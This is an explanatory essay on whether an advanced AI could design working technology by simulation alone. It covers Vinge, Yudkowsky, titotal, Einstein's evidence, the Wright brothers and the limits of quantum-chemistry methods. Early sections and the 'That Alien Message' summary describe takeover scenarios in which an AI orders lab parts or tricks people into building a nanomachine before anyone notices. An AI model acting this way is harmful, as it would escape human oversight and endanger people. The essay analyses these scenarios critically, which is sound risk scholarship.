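# Whether an advanced AI could design in simulation and build things that work the first time

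## What it means for an AI to test a design by simulation

A simulation is a computation that predicts how a physical system will behave. Engineers run simulations to learn whether a bridge will stand or a circuit will switch before anyone builds it. They usually test a prototype as well, because the predictions are never exactly right. Model error is the difference between the predicted and actual behavior. If it is small enough, a design can achieve first-try success, which means it works as intended the first time someone builds it, without physical trial and correction.

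Some accounts of catastrophic risk from AI depend on first-try success becoming routine. In these accounts, a superintelligence, meaning an AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work, replaces most physical experiments with computation and gains new physical technology in days or weeks. Kevin Kelly's *Thinkism* (The Technium, 2008) quotes an early version, in which an AI masters protein design within hours, emails orders to commercial laboratories and has the parts of a working nanodevice two days later. If anything like this is possible, a new weapon could exist before any government had noticed the project. People would have more time to notice and respond if the AI needed laboratories, materials and a string of failed prototypes.

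### Vinge's argument

The reasoning behind the claim goes back at least to *Technological Singularity*, a paper the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. Natural selection tests each design in the world, as an organism that lives or dies. Humans can run "what-if's" on a mental model of the world, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection. Vinge thought that machines running the same what-ifs at much higher speed would surpass humans by as much as humans surpass other animals.

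The comparison covers speed but not accuracy. Natural selection is slow but has no model error, because it tests organisms in the real world. Humans work faster by accepting some model error, and they still build prototypes to catch it. Vinge did see that speed has limits, and doubted that a dog's mind, run very fast for a thousand years, would arrive at any human insight. The same doubt applies to design, because a mind that has the wrong figure for the strength of a steel will get the wrong answer however fast it runs.

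### Mental simulation in human experts

Sotala (2016), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, used research on human expertise to examine how well people mentally simulate what might happen. Much of that research comes from the psychologist Gary Klein. In Klein's account, an expert who recognises a situation mostly just acts, and builds a mental simulation only when the situation is unfamiliar. For example, a firefighter planning an awkward rescue pictures where a harness could attach and whether it would put a dangerous force on the person. These simulations are small and tend to hold about three causal factors and six transition states, which are the successive stages of the imagined situation. Klein suspected that working memory sets the limit.

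Even a tiny simulation can be useful. One of Klein's experts forecast Poland's change to a market economy with three variables: inflation, unemployment and the exchange rate. The forecast was fairly accurate, except that unemployment rose more slowly than he expected because the government closed fewer unproductive plants than it had promised. Adding the government's caution as another variable would correct the model. Sotala expects an AI to be much better equipped for this kind of work. Computer models already run with thousands or tens of thousands of variables, and an explicit model can be inspected and corrected when its forecast is wrong. An AI could also follow several lines of inquiry at once and combine the results.

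Predictions may improve a lot without many more variables. In a long forecasting tournament on world events, the best amateurs predicted events 300 days away better than the other entrants predicted events 100 days away, and some of them spent only a few hours a day on it. This is weak evidence about designing turbine blades, though. The same research also found that people become expert where feedback is quick and clear, as it is for weather forecasters and test pilots, but that long experience adds little where feedback is poor, as it is for intelligence analysts. For a physical design the feedback is measurement, so an AI that simulates machines well must have got measurements from somewhere. Sotala concludes that the limits on prediction are real, that humans may be far from them, and that nobody can rule out an AI becoming a major power within days or weeks.

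### A human precedent: Tesla's turbine

Nikola Tesla claimed he could design machines in his head that worked the first time he built them. In *My Inventions* (1919), he described building each machine in his imagination, running it there, noting whether it was out of balance, and making a physical one only when he could find no more faults. He wrote that it made no difference whether he ran his turbine in thought or in the shop, and that in twenty years "there has not been a single exception" to his machines working as he had planned.

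Tesla's turbine offers a way to check this. Instead of blades, it has a stack of smooth disks. Steam or air enters at the rim, spirals inward through the narrow gaps between the disks, and turns them by friction. The machine works, and Tesla tested it in a shop. *Nikola Tesla U.S. Patent 1,061,142*, on Tesla Universe, reproduces the patent file, which includes a sworn statement from an engineer who watched a trial in Bridgeport, Connecticut, in the summer of 1910.

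According to *The Tesla Turbine* (2026), a technical review, Tesla thought his turbine could deliver 80 to 90% of the fluid's available energy to the shaft, an efficiency that bladed turbines typically reach. Later builders of his design measured about 4%, 16%, 24% and 25%. Klingl (2023), in *Design Guidelines for Tesla Turbines*, got just under 50% from a modern test machine and reported that industry still does not use the design. These were small machines, and nobody has since matched the 200 horsepower that the press reported for Tesla's own steam-driven prototype, so the comparison isn't quite fair to him. Still, Tesla seems to have been right about the principle but to have badly underestimated the losses. Klingl found that simplified equations accurately predict the flow between the disks as long as it stays smooth. Much of the loss, however, arises in the space between the nozzle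 and the rotor.

### What "in its own mind" can mean

When people say an AI could test a design "in its own mind", they may mean any of three processes, each of which goes wrong in a different way.

One is step-by-step reasoning in words and mathematics, such as a language model writes out before it answers. Reasoning can draw on anything in the scientific literature, and it can settle whether a design makes sense at all. It can fail because of a slip in a long derivation or, as with the Polish forecast, because nobody thought to include some factor. In *The Scientist and the Simulator*, the research engineer Melissa Du argues that reasoning suffices where a field has enough theory to derive answers from. Temperature and pressure are enough to predict how a gas behaves, without following each of its 10²⁵ molecules. A human cell can't be summarized by so few variables, because it holds roughly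 10 billion protein molecules and it matters which ones they are.

An AI can also test a design with a learned model, a neural network trained on data to predict physical behaviour without solving the equations each time. A world model is a learned model that predicts what an agent will observe next if it takes a given action. Its knowledge is stored in the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and nobody can read it off as a list of laws. This kind of prediction is the closest to a person's intuition about how a cup will fall. Learned models are fast, but their errors usually grow on cases unlike those in their training data, and a really new design is likely to be such a case.

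The last is a solver, a program that works out a system's behaviour from stated physical equations. A solver is a tool outside the AI's mind, like an accountant's calculator. The AI writes or borrows the code, supplies the inputs and needs computers to run it on. Some solvers perform first-principles calculations, which predict from the basic laws of physics with no quantities fitted to the system being studied. Most engineering solvers also need measured properties of the materials. A solver can solve its equations correctly and still mispredict how the object behaves if the equations omit something or the inputs are inaccurate.

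Which of these approaches will be most useful is an open question, even for virtual worlds. In the Stanford CS348K lecture *Learned World Models vs. Simulators Based on Human-Authored Models* (2025), students debated which approach to choose for a ten-year project to build a simulator for training AI agents. A capable AI would presumably mix them. It might reason about which loads matter, screen thousands of shapes with a learned model, and run a solver on the best few. Du likewise expects reasoning models and models of particular physical systems to work together.

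### The design loop, worked for a bracket

Physical design follows the same loop no matter who or what makes the predictions: gather facts, predict, search for a design, build, measure, and correct. A simple bracket shows where errors can enter. Suppose a flat steel bracket must stick out 100 mm from a wall and hold 500 newtons, the weight of about 50 kg, at its tip. It is 40 mm wide, and its thickness has not been chosen yet.

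The facts to gather are the load and the strength of the steel. A handbook gives 250 megapascals (MPa) as the stress at which a common mild steel starts to bend permanently. The standard formula for a beam fixed at one end gives the greatest stress, which occurs at the wall:

stress = 6 × load × length / (width × thickness²)

The designer then looks for the thinnest safe plate. If the stress must stay below half the steel's strength, the plate must be at least 7.75 mm thick according to the formula. An 8 mm plate is the natural choice, with a predicted stress of 117 MPa and sag of 0.49 mm at the tip.

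Errors can enter at every step.

- **Gathering facts.** The load is 500 newtons at rest, but people drop things on shelves. A load that arrives all at once, even from no height, briefly doubles the stress to about 234 MPa.
- **Predicting.** The formula describes a plain bar in a rigid wall. Bolt holes and sharp corners concentrate stress, and real walls give a little.
- **Searching.** A search for the lightest bracket with no safety margin would settle on about 5.5 mm, where almost any mistake in the formula or the facts is enough to bend it.
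- **Building.** If the plate comes out at 7.5 mm, the stress rises by about 14%.
- **Measuring.** A gauge at the tip records the bracket's sag and any movement of the wall bolts as one number.
- **Correcting.** Suppose the gauge reads 0.7 mm. Calibration means adjusting a simulation's unknown quantities until it matches measurements, and the designer could get a match by making the steel 30% less stiff. But steel's stiffness hardly varies. If the bolts had slipped, the calibrated simulation would fit this bracket and mislead the designer about the next one.

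The 8 mm bracket survives either the sudden load or the thin plate alone, but with both together the stress reaches 267 MPa and the steel bends. A design works the first time only if the combined error stays within the safety margin, which the designer has to choose without knowing the error. This is easy for brackets because the physics is well established, the handbooks are good and extra steel is cheap. The designer can use a thicker plate to make up for what they don't know, so brackets nearly always work the first time. Many designs have no such simple remedy. Increasing the dose of a drug, for example, doesn't add a safety margin.

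Sim-to-real transfer is how well a behaviour learned or designed in simulation, such as a robot's way of walking, works on the physical system.

### Three strengths of the claim

Faster computers speed up prediction and search but do little to speed up building and measuring, which take as long as the materials and instruments take. The experimental bottleneck is the limit that physical tests set on progress, however fast the thinking is. People who say that an AI could "just simulate it" disagree about how far an AI could escape that limit.

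In the strongest version of the claim, an AI needs no experiments. Examples are the scenario Kelly quotes and Eliezer Yudkowsky's scenario of nanotechnology built without trial and error.

A more moderate version holds that an AI would need far fewer experiments. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, part of the online companion to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defends this view. They concede that even very fast minds must sometimes wait for a result, but argue that thinking can replace much of the testing. Old observations may already contain the answer, as they largely did for Einstein, and many quick, unreliable tests may substitute for one slow, reliable test. Sometimes a designer can take the ten best guesses about how the world works, build a device that functions under all of them, and "skip the tests entirely",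 which is the same reasoning as using a thicker plate. As evidence from human practice, they compare software engineers, who release code that half works and then repair it, with space probe engineers, who spend far longer getting the design right before launch because a trial is ruinously expensive.

In the weakest version, the AI still relies on experiments but chooses them better. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought, relies partly on this version. They suggest using the equivalent of millions of years of human research labour to pick and analyse the most useful experiments. They also expect simulation to replace some experiments in fields such as materials science and robotics, and they think a century of technological progress within a decade is more likely than not. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, comes closer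 to the pure version. In a footnote quoted in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a discussion of his 2024 essay, he expects factors other than intelligence to limit AI's effect in the end.

People would get a different amount of warning in each version. If the AI needed no experiments, people would see almost no sign of what it was doing until it placed its orders. If it needed a few, it would have to get access to a laboratory. If it were only good at choosing experiments, it would keep many laboratories busy, and people could easily see that work.

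Kelly rejects the strongest version and doubts the moderate one. He calls the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems "thinkism". His best point is that someone must also test the simulation, and that this testing runs at the pace of the thing simulated. Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence* rests on a similar premise, that accurate simulation takes a lot of real-world data. Both are right about a new simulation, but once it has been checked, engineers can use it for many designs. They tested the beam formula long ago and don't retest it for each new shelf. The number of experiments a design needs therefore depends a good deal on how much it differs from things already measured.

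## How much can be worked out from data that already exist

Old measurements sometimes contain answers that nobody has worked out yet. Astronomers had puzzled over Mercury's orbit for more than fifty years when Albert Einstein explained it in 1915 without needing new observations. An AI that got much more out of old data than people do could skip many of the experiments people would run.

### The falling apple

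Yudkowsky argued in his short story *That Alien Message* (2008) that a great deal can be worked out from existing data. Stars across the galaxy begin to flicker, sending Earth one bit of information per second. One person in a thousand on this Earth is a potential Einstein, so there are millions of them. After a month and a half they have about four million bits, which form a grid of 512 by 256 cells. The flickering then stops for ten years, during which they develop theories of what the grid depicts. The first 128 bits of the next grid discredit one of the two leading theories, and by the fifth grid they can predict almost exactly what they will see. Eventually they work out the senders' physics and biochemistry and trick someone into mixing the ingredients of a nanomachine. The humans represent a fast AI, and the slow, rather dim senders represent us.

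Yudkowsky argues that people waste nearly all the evidence they see. He writes that an ideal reasoner watching a falling apple through a webcam "would invent General Relativity as a hypothesis" by the third frame. General relativity is Einstein's theory of gravity, in which mass curves space and time. The reasoner might still favour Newton's older theory, in which masses attract each other, but it would be considering both.

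Yudkowsky's argument is based on how much information data can hold. On average, one bit can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, so thirty ideal bits could single out one hypothesis among a billion. A webcam frame of 640 by 480 pixels, at 24 bits per pixel, has more than seven million bits, far more than the equations of general relativity take up. His ideal is Solomonoff induction, a mathematical procedure that considers every hypothesis a computer could run, gives simpler ones more weight, and updates those weights on the data. It would need infinite computing power, and he would bet that no real mind will come close to using its evidence that well. He also accepts that even the ideal would learn nothing more from a repeated message, and nothing about a quantity from bits that aren't correlated with it.

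Most of the bits in a picture of an apple have little to do with the law of gravity. The pseudonymous blogger titotal, who has a doctorate in computational physics, based a long reply on this point, *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023). In it, titotal grants that the first few frames of a video would be very informative. As the apple turns, the markings near its middle shift more than those near its edge, which suggests a solid object in three dimensions, and three frames are enough to reveal acceleration. Returns then diminish quickly, and frame 21 adds almost nothing to the first 20. Extra pixels don't necessarily help either, since a 400-megapixel camera with its lens cap on records nothing useful.

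titotal goes on to argue that the video, taken alone, counts against Newton. Two apples falling side by side speed up in the same direction and don't visibly approach each other, although in Newton's theory all masses attract. To explain the fall by attraction, the reasoner has to suppose that something out of view is about 10²⁵ times heavier than anything in the picture. It would be simpler to suppose that the camera is in an accelerating spaceship, or that the ground exerts a constant force on everything. The video also can't show how gravity weakens with distance, because over a one-metre drop it changes by only 3 parts in 10 million. Henry Cavendish did measure the attraction between objects in a laboratory, but he needed a 160 kg ball, a delicate torsion balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts. titotal also reveals that the apple and the grass pictured in the post are computer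 graphics, and that the software behind them contained neither Newton's law of gravity nor Einstein's. An AI that had seen only pictures would have to allow for that possibility.

Some of titotal's figures are wrong, but correcting them doesn't change the conclusion. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons. Each accelerates at 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ m/s², more than ten times titotal's figure, and in empty space they would meet in a little over a day rather than five days. But during a one-metre fall, each apple would move only about 3 picometres towards the other, a small fraction of the width of an atom, and a gentle breeze would push them billions of times harder than their mutual attraction does.

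Evidence for relativity would be harder still to see. Near the Earth, relativity's main correction to Newtonian gravity is about 7 parts in 10 billion, according to Dimopoulos, Graham and colleagues (2008), in *Testing General Relativity with Atom Interferometry*. Over a one-metre fall this comes to

1 m × 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ = 0.7 nanometres.

If each pixel covers a millimetre, the 0.7-nanometre shift due to relativity is about 1.4 million times smaller than a pixel. Averaging helps only slowly, because a millionfold gain in precision takes about a trillion independent measurements. Even a perfect camera would not be enough, because an apple that falls 0.7 nanometres farther than Newton's theory predicts looks exactly like an apple on a planet with very slightly stronger Newtonian gravity, and the reasoner doesn't know the planet's mass. The way the correction varies with height could reveal relativity,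 but Dimopoulos and colleagues estimated that variation at about one part in 10¹⁵ of gravity's pull over ten metres. To detect it, they proposed launching clouds of ultracold rubidium atoms up a ten-metre vacuum tower and tracking them with lasers.

A webcam video of an apple could not confirm general relativity, because it fits Newton's theory and Einstein's equally well. The reasoner would have to rank the two by simplicity. Newton's law is shorter and easier to compute, but Einstein's theory looks more natural to someone who already understands how light behaves, as Einstein did. Yudkowsky claimed only that the reasoner would have thought of general relativity, and titotal's reply mostly defeats a stronger claim than that. A mind that had explored enough geometry might well have included the theory among its candidates.

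The weaker claim is also less useful. titotal remarks that a monkey at a typewriter could write down the equations for gravity, and that the knowledge matters only if it can be used to achieve something. An engineer can't build on a theory that is one of thousands under consideration. The list of theories can still show where to look next, since someone who has thought of general relativity knows to check Mercury's orbit.

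Readers of *That Alien Message* have suggested other things an AI might learn from such a video, including the density of the air from its drag on the object and the construction of the camera from lens flares. One objected that a colour camera records only three numbers per pixel, which discards most of what the light's spectrum could reveal about the materials. The AI could not even work out the strength of gravity unless it knew the frame rate and the size of something in the picture.

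### Einstein and the 1919 eclipse

In the companion to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that general relativity was "clearly correct" before 1919, the year popular accounts give for its confirmation, because it already explained Mercury's orbit. In 1919, British expeditions photographed stars near the Sun during an eclipse and found that the Sun bent their light by roughly the amount Einstein had predicted. Yudkowsky and Soares think our civilisation needs the rule that only new observations count as confirmation because its scientists suffer from hindsight bias and sometimes cheat, but that a careful reasoner wouldn't need it.

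The evidence from Mercury was good. The point of its orbit nearest the Sun, the perihelion, moves slowly around the Sun, mostly because other planets pull on Mercury. In 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier showed that those pulls don't explain all of the movement. The modern figure for the unexplained part is 43 arcseconds (43/3600 of a degree) per century. Will (2018) recounts in *A new general relativistic contribution to Mercury's perihelion advance* that Einstein used this number to filter his attempts at a theory, and eventually rejected a draft because it gave the wrong value. The November 1915 version gave the right value, and it had no adjustable quantity that he could have tuned to get it. Einstein published the calculation on 18 November together with his prediction for the bending of light, according to *The 1919 eclipse results which verified General Relativity and their later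 detractors* (2020).

*Shadow of the Moon and general relativity* (2019) gives the more traditional view that the theory still had to pass a test on something new, because Einstein knew the answer beforehand. This view has some merit, since a theorist who keeps trying theories until one fits will eventually find one that fits by luck. But Einstein tried only a few, so a lucky match this close would have been surprising.

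The eclipse results were also less precise than their fame suggests. *The 1919 measurement of the deflection of light* (Will, 2014) reports that the two expeditions measured 1.98 ± 0.12 and 1.60 ± 0.31 arcseconds. Einstein had predicted 1.75, and the Newtonian value was 0.875. The results were good enough to favour Einstein over Newton but not to test his figure closely, and eclipse measurements hardly improved over the next fifty years. This helps Yudkowsky and Soares's case, since the eclipse data were less precise than the older data.

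Other parts of the history support Yudkowsky and Soares less. Some of the old data was misleading. Two American astronomers had examined photographs from eclipses in 1900 and 1918 and found no bending of starlight. Yudkowsky and Soares also say that the theory waited eight years for a test on new data, but this is true only if the count starts in 1911, when Einstein predicted half the correct value. Expeditions set out to test that prediction in 1914, but war and bad weather stopped them. An accurate measurement then would have contradicted him.

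Mercury's orbit also has a weakness as evidence, because it supplies only a total. If the Sun is slightly flattened at its poles, the perihelion moves a little even under Newton's laws. In the 1960s the physicist Robert Dicke and his collaborators reported enough flattening to account for about 4 arcseconds per century. That suited a rival theory of gravity by Carl Brans and Dicke, which predicted about 39. Two explanations then gave the same answer:

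- Einstein's theory with a round Sun: 43 + 0 = 43
- Brans and Dicke's theory with a flattened Sun: 39 + 4 = 43

Better observations of the perihelion would make the total more precise without revealing how to divide it among its causes. A superintelligence that had only this number could not work out the division, however long it thought. *Solar Oblateness from Archimedes to Dicke* makes the same point about the real dispute, which stayed ambiguous until observations could settle the shape of the Sun. Physicists eventually inferred the shape from the Sun's vibrations. The value in *The Confrontation between General Relativity and Experiment* (2014) is about a hundred times smaller than Dicke's and adds only about 0.03 arcseconds per century to the perihelion's advance. The people who took Mercury's orbit as evidence for general relativity in 1915 were right, but they were assuming that the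 Sun was nearly round, which nobody had measured well enough to confirm.

### Facts about a particular object

An AI that designs machines doesn't have to rediscover gravity, because its training data include physics textbooks. titotal accepts that a real AI would be far less constrained than the one watching the apple. But to predict what a particular object will do, a designer needs to know what it is made of and what state it is in, as well as the laws of physics.

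The same equations govern every block of silicon, the material of most computer chips. But even someone who could solve them perfectly and instantly couldn't work out how well a particular block conducts electricity without knowing its phosphorus content, temperature and defects. Pure silicon conducts poorly. Replacing one silicon atom in ten million with phosphorus makes it conduct more than 100,000 times better, though the block looks exactly the same. The number of electrons free to carry current in pure silicon doubles with roughly every ten degrees of warming. Cracks and misplaced atoms in the crystal also affect how well it conducts.

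Reasoning can narrow these unknowns. If an AI knew which factory made the block, and for what purpose, it could guess the phosphorus content within some range. A technician can get a much better estimate in a few seconds by pressing four small metal probes against the surface and measuring the resistance. The need to measure therefore doesn't always cause a serious delay, though it does require access to the block.

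### The Wright brothers' missing lift

Sometimes the fact is on record but the record is wrong. When Wilbur and Orville Wright designed their early gliders, they used the accepted formula for lift, which Centennial of Flight's *The Wright Story* gives as:

lift = lift coefficient × pressure coefficient × wing area × speed²

The pressure coefficient is the air's force, in pounds, on a flat plate of one square foot moving at one mile per hour. The accepted value, 0.005, came from the eighteenth-century engineer John Smeaton. The lift coefficient compares a wing's lift with the force on a flat plate of the same area. The Wrights took theirs from a table by the German glider pioneer Otto Lilienthal.

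The Wright brothers designed their 1901 glider to lift its own 100 pounds and a 150-pound pilot when they flew it as a kite in a 15-mile-per-hour wind. According to NASA, it could barely lift itself. The brothers measured only a third of the lift they had calculated.

These flights could not show which coefficient was wrong, because lift depends on the product of the two. Smeaton's figure might have been three times too high, or Lilienthal's might have been, or each might have been too high by a smaller factor. All of these explanations fit every flight equally well, and more flights would only have measured the same product.

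The Wrights needed an experiment in which Smeaton's coefficient cancelled out. They mounted a small curved wing and a flat plate on a bicycle wheel so that the wind on one opposed the wind on the other. Both were exposed to the same wind, so neither its speed nor the coefficient affected the balance. In *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute* (1901), a letter of 6 October to an engineer who advised the brothers, Wilbur reported that the wing should have balanced the plate at an angle of 5° according to Lilienthal's table, but that it took 18°. He said he was "absolutely certain" that the table was badly wrong. He had also traced much of the error in their earlier calculations to Smeaton's value of 0.005, and saw no good reason to use more than 0.0033.

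Ten days later, after tests in a trough with a fan at one end, Wright thought Lilienthal "very much nearer the truth" than the brothers had supposed. The bicycle test was hard to control and had misled him. The trough tests also showed that lift depended a good deal on the shape of a wing's curve. At 5°, one shape lifted only about two-thirds as well as a regular curve. His figures for that shape, combined with a pressure coefficient of 0.0033, agreed very well with the glider flights. This suggests that lift had fallen short of predictions partly because the brothers applied Lilienthal's table to a wing unlike the ones he had tested.

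The brothers then built a better wind tunnel. By December 1901 they had tested between 100 and 200 model wings, and according to NASA they used these data to solve the gliders' problems in their 1902 design. The value of 0.0033 is close to NASA's modern calculation of 0.00327, which also depends on measurement because it starts from a measured drag coefficient for a flat plate.

A better reader could probably have avoided the trouble with the pressure coefficient. Published values ranged from 0.0027 to 0.005, and on 26 September, before the bicycle test, Wilbur Wright had already noted that the aviation researcher Samuel Langley and the US Weather Bureau had found about 0.0032. Octave Chanute, the recipient of the letters, pointed out that the high values came from experiments in natural wind and the low ones from still air. Wilbur explained that gusts strike suddenly, so a measuring instrument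 swings past the true pressure, and averaging its highest and lowest readings exaggerates the force. An AI that had read everything in print in 1899 would have seen that 0.005 was doubtful, and it might well have settled on a figure near 0.0033 without flying anything. But it could not have looked up the lift of most of the wing shapes the Wrights tested that autumn, because nobody had measured it.

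### Which unknowns need a measurement

Existing data can reveal an unknown only if the data would look different had the unknown had another value. Smeaton's coefficient affected the results of many old experiments, so someone who compared them carefully could recover it. The amount of phosphorus in a particular block of silicon can't be worked out from existing data unless somebody has already tested that block. General relativity has a detectable effect on Mercury's orbit, but its effect on the apple is far too small for the camera to record.

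With more thought, an AI can therefore find contradictions between published results, correct for the faults of old instruments, and draw new conclusions from known laws. It can also identify the one measurement that would separate two explanations, as the bicycle wheel was meant to do. But more thought won't let it recover a quantity that left no trace in the data, or separate two quantities that always appear as a sum or product.

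When existing data don't settle a question, a designer may still be able to build something that works whatever the answer is, as Yudkowsky and Soares suggest. Their example in the companion to *If Anyone Builds It* is the GPS satellites, which they say engineers programmed with two clocks, one that used Einstein's theory and one that did not. This works well for one question with two answers, but ten independent questions with two answers each make 1,024 combinations, and a machine that works in all of them may be impossible to build. For a wing or a material that nobody has tested, a designer can also try to calculate the missing property from known equations, but this helps only if the calculation is accurate enough and finishes in time.

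## Calculating how atoms behave from quantum mechanics

Electrons bind atoms together, and their energy determines whether a molecule is stable, how quickly it reacts and how well a solid conducts electricity. Since 1926, physicists have known the equation that governs electrons. In theory, an AI with enough computing power could calculate these properties from first principles, without a laboratory. But computers can solve the equation exactly only for very small systems, and every practical method uses approximations that reduce accuracy so that the calculation can finish.

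### The equation and its size

The equation is Schrödinger's:

Hψ = Eψ

E is the energy. The wavefunction ψ assigns a number to every possible arrangement of the electrons. H stands for the operations that calculate the electrons' energy of motion and the energy from their attraction to the atomic nuclei and their repulsion from one another. The repulsion prevents a computer from dealing with the electrons one at a time, because it makes each electron's likely position depend on where all the others are. ψ therefore has to cover every combination of positions.

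Suppose a computer stores ψ on a grid with K points along each dimension. One electron can be at any of K³ points, so N electrons have K³ᴺ combinations. In a follow-up to the post about the apple, titotal applies this to table salt. One sodium atom and one chlorine atom have 28 electrons between them, so with just ten grid points per dimension ψ takes up

10^(3 × 28) = 10⁸⁴ numbers,

which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. titotal also gives the repeating unit of titanium dioxide 1,000 electrons, which is a mistake. In rutile, its commonest form, the unit has two titanium atoms with 22 electrons each and four oxygen atoms with 8 each, or 76 electrons in all. Its wavefunction would take up 10²²⁸ numbers instead of titotal's 10³⁰⁰⁰, which is no more feasible.

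A chemist usually wants only E, or the difference in E between two arrangements of the atoms, and practical methods save work by never writing out the full table of ψ's values.

### Three approximations and what they cost

Density functional theory (DFT) is the standard approximate method for computing the energies of electrons in molecules and solids. It replaces ψ with the electron density, the average amount of electronic charge at each point in space. On the same grid, the density of salt takes 1,000 numbers to store, while ψ takes 10⁸⁴. A DFT program starts with an estimated density, calculates the average force on an electron, solves for the electrons one at a time, adds up their densities to get a new total, and repeats until the density stops changing.

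In 1964 Pierre Hohenberg and Walter Kohn proved that this simplification loses nothing in principle, because the density of the lowest-energy state determines the energy. In practice, the calculation needs an exchange-correlation functional, a formula that turns the density into the part of the energy that depends on how electrons avoid one another. Nobody knows the exact formula, so chemists choose among hundreds of approximations. The simplest, the local density approximation (LDA), treats the electrons around each point as if they belonged to a uniform gas. Other functionals also use the rate at which the density changes from place to place. Hybrid functionals add a term computed from the wavefunctions of individual electrons, which takes more computation. *Functional and Density-Driven Errors in Density Functional Theory* (2026) checked functionals against more accurate calculations and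 found that the more elaborate ones improve accuracy little for metals.

GW, named after two quantities in its equations, usually starts from a DFT result. It corrects the energies needed to add an electron to a material or remove one, by estimating how the other electrons shift and partly offset the change in charge. Most versions leave out the attraction between an electron and the hole it leaves behind, and the effect of the atoms' vibrations.

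Coupled cluster starts from a simple wavefunction in which each electron responds only to the average of the others. It then adds corrections for two electrons moving in response to each other, then three, and so on. The usual version, CCSD(T), treats pairs in full, approximates triples, and leaves out larger groups. Chemists use it as the standard of accuracy for small molecules, but it can fail if the starting wavefunction is badly wrong, as often happens with clusters of metal atoms.

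| Method | Cost grows as | Cost of doubling the system | Cost of a system ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFT with a simple functional | N³ | 8 times | 1,000 times |
| GW | N⁴ | 16 times | 10,000 times |
| Coupled cluster, CCSD(T) | N⁷ | 128 times | 10 million times |

A computer a thousand times faster could handle a system ten times larger with density functional theory (DFT), but only 2.7 times larger with coupled cluster. Better algorithms would help an AI much more than extra hardware.

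### titotal's band-gap example

titotal asked how long it would take to calculate the band gap of any given material to within 1%. A band gap is a range of energies that electrons in a solid can't have. It determines the colour of an LED and which light a solar cell absorbs, and transistors depend on it. titotal supposed that a 128-core computer takes one minute to run LDA on 100 outer electrons, and that GW takes N times as long as LDA.

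| Outer electrons | LDA | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

Real programs have other constant factors, so these times show only how running time grows. Even the slow method wasn't accurate enough. In the 2006 comparison that titotal used, LDA was often wrong by a factor of two or more, and a fast version of GW was sometimes off by 20% or more. The full version of GW was off by 7% for calcium oxide, 11% for zinc oxide and 8% for diamond. titotal concluded that no current technique could guarantee accuracy to within 1%, however long it ran.

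That was still true in 2025, when *Many-body perturbation theory vs. density functional theory* (Großmann, Thieme and colleagues) compared four versions of GW with two of the best DFT functionals. On the 94 materials that every method could handle, the best GW version missed the measured gap by an average of 0.3 electronvolts (eV), and the better functional missed it by 0.58 eV. An error of 0.3 eV is enough to turn a green LED blue or orange. The calculations used several million processor hours, even though the three most computationally demanding versions of GW covered only materials with six or fewer atoms in the repeating unit. The most accurate version finished for 101 of 171 such materials. For these three versions, the researchers accepted numerical errors of up to 0.1 eV, which is more than 1% of any gap below 10 eV.

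Some of the disagreement came from the measurements. For beryllium selenide, the best GW version gave a gap of 3.98 eV, while the experimental value in the dataset was 5.5 eV. A later X-ray experiment measured 3.8 ± 0.2 eV, and Großmann and colleagues think the older experiment had measured a different transition. A calculation can therefore be accurate enough to reveal a bad measurement, and some of the available data isn't accurate enough to check a calculation to within 1%.

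Some of the agreement was luck. The same method gave diamond a gap of 5.64 eV, close to the measured 5.5 eV, but only because two errors nearly cancelled. One of them, leaving out the atoms' vibrations, raises the gap by about 0.4 eV. Correcting only that error would make the prediction less accurate.

### How small energy errors become large rate errors

Chemical reactions are even less forgiving, because their rates depend exponentially on energy:

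rate ∝ exp(−E/RT)

Here E is the barrier, the energy that molecules must gain before they can react, R is the gas constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature RT is about 0.592 kilocalories per mole (kcal/mol), so errors in the barrier have these effects:

- An error of 1 kcal/mol changes the predicted rate by a factor of exp(1/0.592), or about 5.
- An error of 3 kcal/mol changes it by a factor of exp(3/0.592), or about 160.

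With the larger error, a reaction predicted to take an hour might take nearly a week. Chemists call an error of 1 kcal/mol or less "chemical accuracy", but an error of 1 kcal/mol can still make a predicted rate wrong by a factor of five, which can ruin a design that needs two reactions to run at matching rates.

An error in an energy barrier changes the predicted rate less at higher temperatures. At 700 kelvin, roughly the temperature of an ammonia plant, an error of 3 kcal/mol changes the rate only about ninefold. But Abdallah, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Machine-learned exchange-correlation functionals for molecules, solids, and reactive surfaces*, note that the choice of functional can leave predicted rates of ammonia synthesis uncertain by up to a factor of 100. At 700 kelvin, a hundredfold difference in rate corresponds to a difference of about 6.4 kcal/mol in the barrier.

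The balance between two forms of a substance also depends exponentially on the energy difference between them. Some metal compounds switch between two magnetic states as they warm up, which chemists call spin crossover. *How Accurately Can We Describe Spin Crossover?* (2026) reports that several functionals can't predict the energy difference between the states even to within 15 kilojoules per mole (3.6 kcal/mol). At room temperature, an error of that size changes the predicted ratio of the two states more than 400-fold.

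Errors matter less in comparisons. If a functional puts the barriers for two similar catalysts too high by the same 3 kcal/mol, it still correctly predicts which one is faster and by how much. Chemists can therefore use a rough method to choose among candidates, but not to predict how fast the chosen one will work.

### Machine-learned functionals

Machine learning can improve accuracy without adding much computation. Researchers compute energies for many small molecules with a computationally demanding method, train a neural network to reproduce them, and use the network in faster calculations on larger systems. *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning* (Luise, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents Skala, a neural network from Microsoft Research trained to serve as the exchange-correlation functional, with the rest of DFT left unchanged.

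Like many functionals that need little computation, Skala uses the electron density at each point in space, its rate of change from point to point, and the electrons' kinetic energy. Its neural network then combines information from different points around each atom, which lets it account for longer-range effects that normally require a hybrid functional. The network is tiny by current standards, with 385,217 adjustable numbers.

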